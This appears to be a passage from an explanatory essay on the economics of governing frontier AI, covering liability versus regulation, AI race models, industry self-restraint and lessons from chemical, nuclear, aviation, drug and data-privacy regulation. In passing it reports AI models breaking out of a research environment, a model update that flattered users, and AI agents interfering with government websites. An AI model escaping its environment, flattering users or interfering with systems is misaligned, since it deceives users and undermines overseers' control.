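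Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a voluntary trial. They write that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The release shows that companies sometimes do this, but one example doesn't show that they do it as often as they should.

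Three assumptions weaken the 2026 paper's case for approval. First, the paper evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs, which it assumes the regulator shares. If the developer is right about the risk instead, the regulator's decision is mistaken. Second, the paper assumes that developers are never more worried than society, yet Amodei has described the dangers in stronger terms than Sacks and other officials have. Third, the developer starts with a finished system, so the 2023 objection that developers facing only an approval process will build something too risky cannot arise.

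A trial also has to measure the right things. Because the harm from errors of general-purpose AI models is so hard to quantify, Kaivanto considers these models poorly suited to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products on a limited scale under supervision. If a release is irreversible, trials have no role in the 2026 model, and the regulator allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest.

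Liability does better in other models. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans examines how regulation affects the choice between two competing technologies, and finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. They suggest that the American reliance on lawsuits suits those conditions, while European rules suit cases where developers and regulators disagree more.

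### Courts or regulators?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) offers a more general way to choose between liability and regulation, based on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell suggests that liability suits the ordinary accidents that make up most court cases, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. Frontier AI developers have some features that favor liability and others that favor regulation.

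#### Who knows the risk better?

Liability works well when the company knows more than the state, because the company can then choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. Frontier developers know more about their own unreleased models. METR needed eleven weeks of inside access to assess one question about Anthropic's research. But developers may know less than governments about how terrorists or foreign intelligence services would use a model. For the least understood risks, such as loss of control, neither side knows much, so this factor favours neither liability nor regulation. Government testers who work with developers could narrow the gap in knowledge for some dangers.

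#### Can the company pay?

A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention, a tenth of what prevention is worth to society.

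The largest developers can pay for most ordinary harms, but the internet takeover that Amodei fears could cost several times Anthropic's annualised revenue as of August 2026. Much smaller damages could bankrupt a small company that adapts a downloaded model. The worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, might leave no working court to award damages.

Insurance could help, because an insurer that can observe a company's precautions will charge a careful company less, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. But Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. This leaves more of the risk with developers. Developers that can pay damages should then be more careful, but victims may receive less when a developer can't pay.

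#### Would anyone sue?

Someone who receives bad medical advice from a chatbot knows which company to blame, but a victim of voice-cloning fraud may never learn which program the criminal used. Even if investigators identify the program, its developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm.

In theory, courts can make up for this by raising damages. If only one victim in five can prove a case, awarding five times the harm restores the developer's reason to be careful. But raising damages also makes it more likely that the developer can't pay, so it works worst for the largest harms. A developer with $100 billion that caused $50 billion of harm could pay ordinary damages, but not the $250 billion that five-fold damages would require.

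#### What does each system cost to run?

Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is harmed, whereas regulators inspect safe and unsafe companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. These estimates cover accidents in general, and lawsuits about AI could well cost more because experts would have to explain how a model behaved.

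Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator can examine them without a huge staff, though testing each model properly may still be expensive. Examining every business that uses AI to sort job applications or answer customers would cost far more, and people harmed by those uses can more often identify whom to sue.

For frontier developers, then, better knowledge of the risks favours liability, while the potential for catastrophic or untraceable harm favours regulation. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better, because each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses: regulators lack perfect information, and some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. A rule could require every frontier developer to run certain tests. Liability would then give a developer that knows its model is unusually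 risky a reason to do more, unless passing the tests protects it from lawsuits.

### Has anyone measured the assumptions?

The most important unmeasured quantity is the share of dangerous flaws that laboratory tests catch before release. A high share would strengthen Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay, while a low one, with most flaws discovered through ordinary use, would strengthen Gans's case for early adoption, at least where harm is reversible. So far there are only examples on each side, which don't establish a general detection rate. Benchmarks missed the errors of the warmer-sounding models, but OpenAI learned before release that its models could break out of a research environment.

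Developers could estimate a detection rate by recording whether they found each serious flaw in the laboratory, during a limited trial or after general release. The record would miss flaws nobody has found, but it would help a regulator judge whether a year of testing comes close to the 52% detection rate that made waiting worthwhile in the example.

Reversibility also needs separate estimates for different kinds of release. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Even a model on its own servers may be hard to withdraw once hospitals and banks depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman use a single number for all these cases, a 50% chance that adoption can't be reversed, and they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their model.

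Some effects of liability have been measured outside AI. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. That suggests the prospect of lawsuits can discourage innovation as well as carelessness. But we don't know how many of the implants that weren't developed would have been safe, so we can't tell whether the fall did more harm than good.

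Guerreiro and colleagues cite surveys that found large differences among experts and the public over AI's economic effects. But the policy in their 2026 paper depends more narrowly on how developers' beliefs about harm compare with regulators', and on whose beliefs are closer to the truth.

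## When do competing companies restrain themselves?

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, though no law required it to. People who favour self-regulation expect more decisions like this, because a reckless company can lose customers, staff and insurance cover, and can be held liable in court. These risks restrain a company only if they outweigh what it gains by getting ahead of its rivals.

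### Customers and staff

Customers can leave a company they distrust, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Flattery is easy to spot in a chat, but users can't tell from one whether the developer skipped a test for knowledge of biological weapons. Most of the people harmed by skipping that test wouldn't be customers.

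*Trust or Check?* (2026) models self-restraint as a game between AI companies and users, who can rely on a system or pay to monitor it. The cost of monitoring is a key influence on whether companies build safe systems. If it is high, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users. Published test results would lower that cost, so customer pressure may depend on disclosure rules.

Companies that act cautiously may also lose customers. In the October 2026 filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that delaying or restricting a model to test it further could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Such filings list almost everything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how large the loss would be.

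Employees have a lot of leverage for such a small group, because few people know how to train a frontier model. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives". According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, but the sale went ahead in November and was the largest on record. Resignations can also weaken the pressure for restraint inside a company, since the people who stay are probably less worried than those who leave.

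### Insurers and courts

An insurer can charge a careless company more, demand precautions or refuse to cover it. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurance has become the most important regulator of how American businesses use AI, but that it mostly regulates "by withdrawal". More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. A few specialist insurers set conditions instead. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. These specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million.

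Insurers can do least about the largest harms. They stay solvent by pooling losses that don't all happen at once, but a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 connected claims. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and insurers have no financial reason to make the company careful about losses above that limit.

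The evidence is too weak to support Allen's ranking of insurance above every other regulator. The applications show what insurers want to stop covering, but not how many businesses have given up using AI as a result. They also affect businesses that use AI more directly than they affect the developers of frontier models.

Lawsuits can cost companies more. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company earned that much in about eight days at its August 2026 rate, but it was a much larger share of revenue when Anthropic agreed to it in 2025. Allen cites a count by Testudo Global in which US lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Testudo sells AI insurance, so it benefits from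 concern about lawsuits.

The victims in these cases can be identified, such as authors whose work a company copied, or the parents who sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. As Shavell's analysis implies, courts restrain companies less when victims can't trace the harm or the company can't pay for it. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe business customers, which leaves the rest of the risk with those businesses and eventually with consumers.

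### Standards and public opinion

Technical standards put pressure on a company when customers, insurers or judges ask whether it has followed them. Compliance takes staff time and sometimes requires a redesign. AI has few widely accepted standards. Allen compares insuring AI without them to selling fire insurance without knowing whether wood burns more easily than brick. The association of US state insurance regulators issued guidance on AI in 2023, but it covers only insurers' own use of AI. Even with more standards, the companies that know enough to write them could make their existing practices the standard.

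Public opinion does a company little harm until it changes what people buy, where they work or how they vote. By October 2026, Americans had spent months debating AI agents that interfered with government websites and health data. Even so, founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were celebrating the White House's refusal to regulate, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Theory offers little guidance on when public alarm starts to harm companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of models of social behaviour, lists the effect of public scandals on AI developers' incentives as an open question.

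### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks these pressures are stronger than they look. In his November 2026 essay, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then lead the others to adopt it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can copy safety techniques once a company publishes them, and careful practices help that company attract talented people. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the industry.

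His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it is decentralised, like Adam Smith's invisible hand.

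Amodei admits that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". His strategy also contains a tension, since a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

This account comes from an interested party and gives no count of the practices that spread or failed to. The mechanism he describes should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy at little cost, but slowing down is expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone, and that it expected to lose to rivals unless it got AI to improve AI. A month later, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so it will bear some of the cost alone. But he also proposed legal speed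 limits for the whole industry, which would be unnecessary if he expected the Race to the Top to slow everyone down.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build a powerful AI, where finishing first is nearly all that matters. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

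The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is

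*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two teams, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.9, so this adds about 0.009 to the team's expected payoff. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases its risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The race then ends in disaster half the time, though both teams would have been better off staying at 0.9.

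With five teams, each expects to win only one race in five, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by just 0.002. The cut still adds a percentage point to its chance of winning. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2. The table gives the chance of disaster for these cases and for teams that know more, still with *μ* equal to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
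| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public and *e* is 1, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level a rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. With two teams, the average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third.

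Adding rivals can reduce risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is capable enough not to take risks.

This complicates the case for disclosure rules, which people on both sides of the regulation debate support. But the danger in the model comes from knowing how capable the teams are. Because the teams can't make agreements, the model can't show the value of knowing whether a rival has kept one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, though mergers would run into antitrust law and the fear of concentrated power.

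The model also has a single finish line and leaves out customers and courts. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that AI may need some safety just to be useful. The objection is convincing for reliability, since few people would pay for a coding agent that deletes their files, but less convincing for dangers that buyers never see. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator.

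### When do rules or pledges help?

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors add a simple form of regulation to their own race model. Companies race over many rounds. A company that ignores safety works *v* times as fast, but a disaster wipes out its gains with probability *p*. It also earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. The researchers use evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when players copy whoever is doing well.

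Suppose two companies race for a prize of 100, ignoring safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Leaving aside smaller costs and income along the way, a company's average gain per unit of time is:

| | Its rival is safe | Its rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The company is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **The company is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

Each company does better by ignoring safety, whatever the other does. Yet both would be better off if both were safe.

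The result changes with the chance of disaster. In a short race for a large prize, Han and colleagues find three zones:

- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*, companies ignore safety and are better off on average for doing so.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), companies ignore safety although they would all gain from being safe.
- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), the danger is large enough to make companies choose safety without a rule.

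With *v* at 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%, and regulation improves the outcome only between them. Below 33% it holds back useful risk-taking, and above 78% it is unnecessary. Safe behaviour spreads more easily in long races, where steady income matters more than the final prize.

The lowest zone looks less attractive to people outside the race. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racing companies earn, and in the basic model only the reckless company suffers the disaster. Sharing the damage among all the racers didn't change their results, but counting harm to bystanders could. The companies might benefit from accepting a 30% chance of disaster even if that risk would be terrible for everyone else. A regulator would also need to know *p* and *v*, which nobody can measure under deep uncertainty.

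Voluntary agreements could avoid that second problem, and they don't require anyone to know in advance which zone the race is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that can either promise each other to be safe and accept a penalty if they cheat, or refuse to promise and take risks openly without a penalty. When the danger is low, open risk-takers do best and innovation continues. At the lower end of the middle zone, the most successful companies promise to be safe, punish partners who cheat, and drop their own precautions if the other company refuses to promise, so a company that refuses no longer competes against a slow, careful rival.

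This result supports only pledges backed by penalties. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies promise safety and then break the promise. The model also assumes that others can see a breach, which is doubtful for work inside an AI laboratory. An outside institution, rather than a rival, can impose the penalty with similar results, but the voluntary agreement then starts to resemble regulation.

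The need for rules may also depend on who influences whom. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a version of the race in which a few developers have far more connections than the rest. In that version, private and common interests conflict considerably less, so there is less need for regulation.

### Restraint under threat of law

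A company may also restrain itself to avoid being regulated by law. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls future government regulation the most obvious pressure behind self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers can campaign for a law, but organising takes time and money. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily giving consumers enough of what they want that campaigning for the rest is no longer worthwhile.

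Suppose that a safety law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign certain to win it would cost 30. If companies volunteer safeguards worth 70, only 30 remains to be gained, and the campaign isn't worth the trouble. The public is about as well off as it would be after paying for a campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Now suppose the campaign might fail. It is worthwhile only if its chance of success, multiplied by what remains to be gained, exceeds 30:

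| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Voluntary safeguards needed to head it off |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 70 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 30% or less | 0 |

In this example, the companies stop offering anything well before a law becomes impossible. Anything that makes campaigning more expensive, including lobbying against it, has the same effect.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more when membership was higher. The result fits the theory, but places with many conservationists probably also have more customers and employees who care about pollution, and they may account for some of the effect.

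Governments can also weaken the threat of regulation by sponsoring voluntary programmes. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers programmes in which a government offers good publicity and modest technical help to companies that meet environmental goals. Lyon argues that these programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked stronger ones, rather than the cheap substitute for inefficient regulation that earlier papers had described.

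### If the government rules out a law

The American government comes close to ruling out federal rules for AI. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curb the states' power to regulate it, and in September 2026 he called the companies' voluntary accord "almost a constitution", KQED reports. If Maxwell and colleagues are right, companies facing almost no threat of federal rules can be expected to offer little beyond measures that pay for themselves, for example by attracting recruits or preventing lawsuits. The accord would then be closer to the weak tool Lyon describes than to a concession made to avoid a law.

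Some companies' actions that autumn don't fit this prediction. Anthropic delayed a model, and several leading companies asked for binding limits. One reason may be that companies still face the threat of government action. States have already passed AI laws, a later Congress could act, and the administration itself used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. Another reason may come from the race models, in which a company in Han's middle zone would cut corners if left alone but would gain from a law that made everyone stop. Such a company could ask for that law out of self-interest, concern for safety, or both.

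If companies restrain themselves because a government says it might legislate, they should do so more as a bill becomes more likely to pass, and in ways that resemble its contents. Each would still prefer its rivals to bear the cost, since all the companies benefit if some of them avert the law. The threat should also work better for harms that voters understand, such as fake nude images of schoolchildren, than for risky research they never hear about. If the bill fails, the theory predicts that companies will drop the most expensive safeguards first. If a company kept them anyway, that would be evidence that something other than the threat of law was restraining it.

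## What happened in other industries?

Some industries promised to regulate themselves, or came under preventive rules, long enough ago for researchers to study the results. The best data on self-regulation come from American chemical companies. Their larger plants have had to report releases of toxic chemicals every year since 1987, so researchers can compare the releases of companies that joined the industry's voluntary programme with those of companies that stayed out.

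### A promise without a penalty

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to adopt.

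The codes listed more than 100 management practices but no results that a company had to achieve. The pollution code asked for continuing reductions, for example, and left each company to decide how large they should be. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

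A programme like this can attract companies with poor records that want to look respectable (adverse selection). Once inside, they can adopt the codes on paper and skip the expensive work, because nobody can tell (moral hazard). But regular meetings can embarrass companies that fall behind and spread good methods, so the programme might have worked without penalties.

King and Lenox tested this with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

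Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, members' slower improvement relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. So King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster, but less confident that it had made them improve more slowly. They also suggested that it may have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies outside it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

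Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and dealt with the differences between members and non-members in another way. They looked for something that makes a company more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may persuade Dow to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana. (The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it everywhere.)

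They found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across all the plants, so membership set a plant back by nearly four years. The earlier draft found an increase in only some versions of the analysis, so the exact figure is less reliable than the conclusion that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution, which all three papers support.

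The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe a reportable accident as one that kills someone or puts at least three people in hospital. A second method, which matches members with non-members that look similar, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

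A likely reason the same programme prevented accidents but not pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies that already want to avoid accidents can use advice on how to do it. Advice on pollution does less if following it costs the company money and the benefit goes to someone else.

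The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added security rules that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a modest improvement. But confirming that a company has a management system doesn't show that it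 pollutes less, and certification gave the association no new reason to punish a company that had the right paperwork.

### Hostages of each other

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, takes its title from a common view among the institute's members that another serious accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. On this view, each utility's investment depended on how well the worst utility ran its plants.

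The institute regularly sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, and it grades the plant on what they find. Chief executives learn the grades at a private meeting, where those with the worst plants have to face their peers. The utilities' mutual insurer has also used the grades to set premiums, charging more for plants with bad grades.

Embarrassment alone didn't always work. The institute warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which Rees called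 the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

Utilities also had less reason than most companies to hide good ideas from one another. Each generally had a local monopoly with prices that state officials approved, so one utility couldn't take another's customers by cutting corners.

Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care, though, because there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities would have learned something from the accident without an institute. The two layers of inspection also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse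 plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

In aviation, the US government had all the legal power it needed but still relied heavily on manufacturers to check their own aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but US law lets the agency authorise the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The obvious reason is that the people who designed a new aircraft usually understand it best.

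Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus began selling a more efficient rival. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the new model without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials didn't learn of the change.

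Faulty sensor readings triggered the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that some Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. It also found that the FAA had estimated after the first crash that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

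The FAA had delegated some certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so the 737 MAX doesn't prove that delegation always fails. Nobody knows whether the FAA's own engineers would have caught the flaw. But the employees who checked the aircraft for the government depended on Boeing for their careers, and Boeing, under pressure from a rival, had a good deal of influence over what its regulator knew.

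### What preventive rules have cost

American drug law was already preventive before 1962. A company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could sell the drug after a fixed period, normally 60 days, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval however long it took, so a drug now stayed off the market if the evidence was unclear.

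In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 amendments to US drug law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from the earlier period to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. The model implied that introductions would have stayed near their old level without the law.

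He also looked for benefits from the law. If many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors should have noticed and prescribed them less over time. He saw little sign of this, so he concluded that the law had saved patients little money on useless drugs. Overall, he estimated that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Later work weakened both halves of the calculation. After 1962 the FDA also had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third, though doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. This weakens the argument that people learn about a product by using it. A controlled trial can show whether a drug works, but a doctor who sees a few dozen patients may never find out, because patients often recover or get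 worse for reasons unrelated to the drug.

The decline in new drugs had also begun before the law, and other countries had one too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, the comparison can attribute at most a further halving to stricter American rules. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 suggests.

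Japan's nuclear shutdown shows how a precaution can kill people other than those it was meant to protect. After an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the country's other reactors also stopped, and by May 2012 none was running. American utilities had feared since Three Mile Island that one company's accident would close everyone's plants in this way. Japanese power companies burned more imported fuel to replace the lost power, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions.

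Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes as much. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 on 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. Prices rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of prices from national trends. They worked in three steps:

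1. When the price of electricity rose by 10%, households used about 3% less of it after a short delay, with the clearest response in winter.
2. Deaths rose in very cold weather. A day below freezing increased the monthly death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day.
3. Cold weather killed more people where electricity was more expensive.

Together these effects imply about 320 additional deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. Extending the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500.

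Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. This conclusion depends on their national estimate, which assumes that people outside the cities they studied face similar temperatures and respond in the same way. Within those cities, they attribute 1,280 deaths to higher prices. That is slightly fewer than the 1,362 deaths they cite from the accident, which combine a projected 130 from radiation with a count of 1,232 from the evacuation.

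The comparison also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other reactors could not have saved the people who died because of Fukushima. It could only prevent future accidents, and the study doesn't estimate how likely those were or how many people they would have killed. The study does show that regulators who count only the dangers of operating a reactor overlook the large harm that closing it can cause.

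The estimate also leaves out some other deaths, including those from air pollution when power stations burn more coal and oil. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that government campaigns to save electricity during the shortage also increased deaths, mainly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of electricity prices on deaths in hot weather, so the two studies probably cover mostly different deaths.

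A rule's harm can be even harder to see when the rule keeps products from being made. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases then fell by 47.2%.

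Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that raises the cost of developing apps prevents successes as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, though partly because of a trend that had started earlier.

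Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would need to work with recent versions of its software, and it then began its first large removal of old apps. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, close to its earlier losses.

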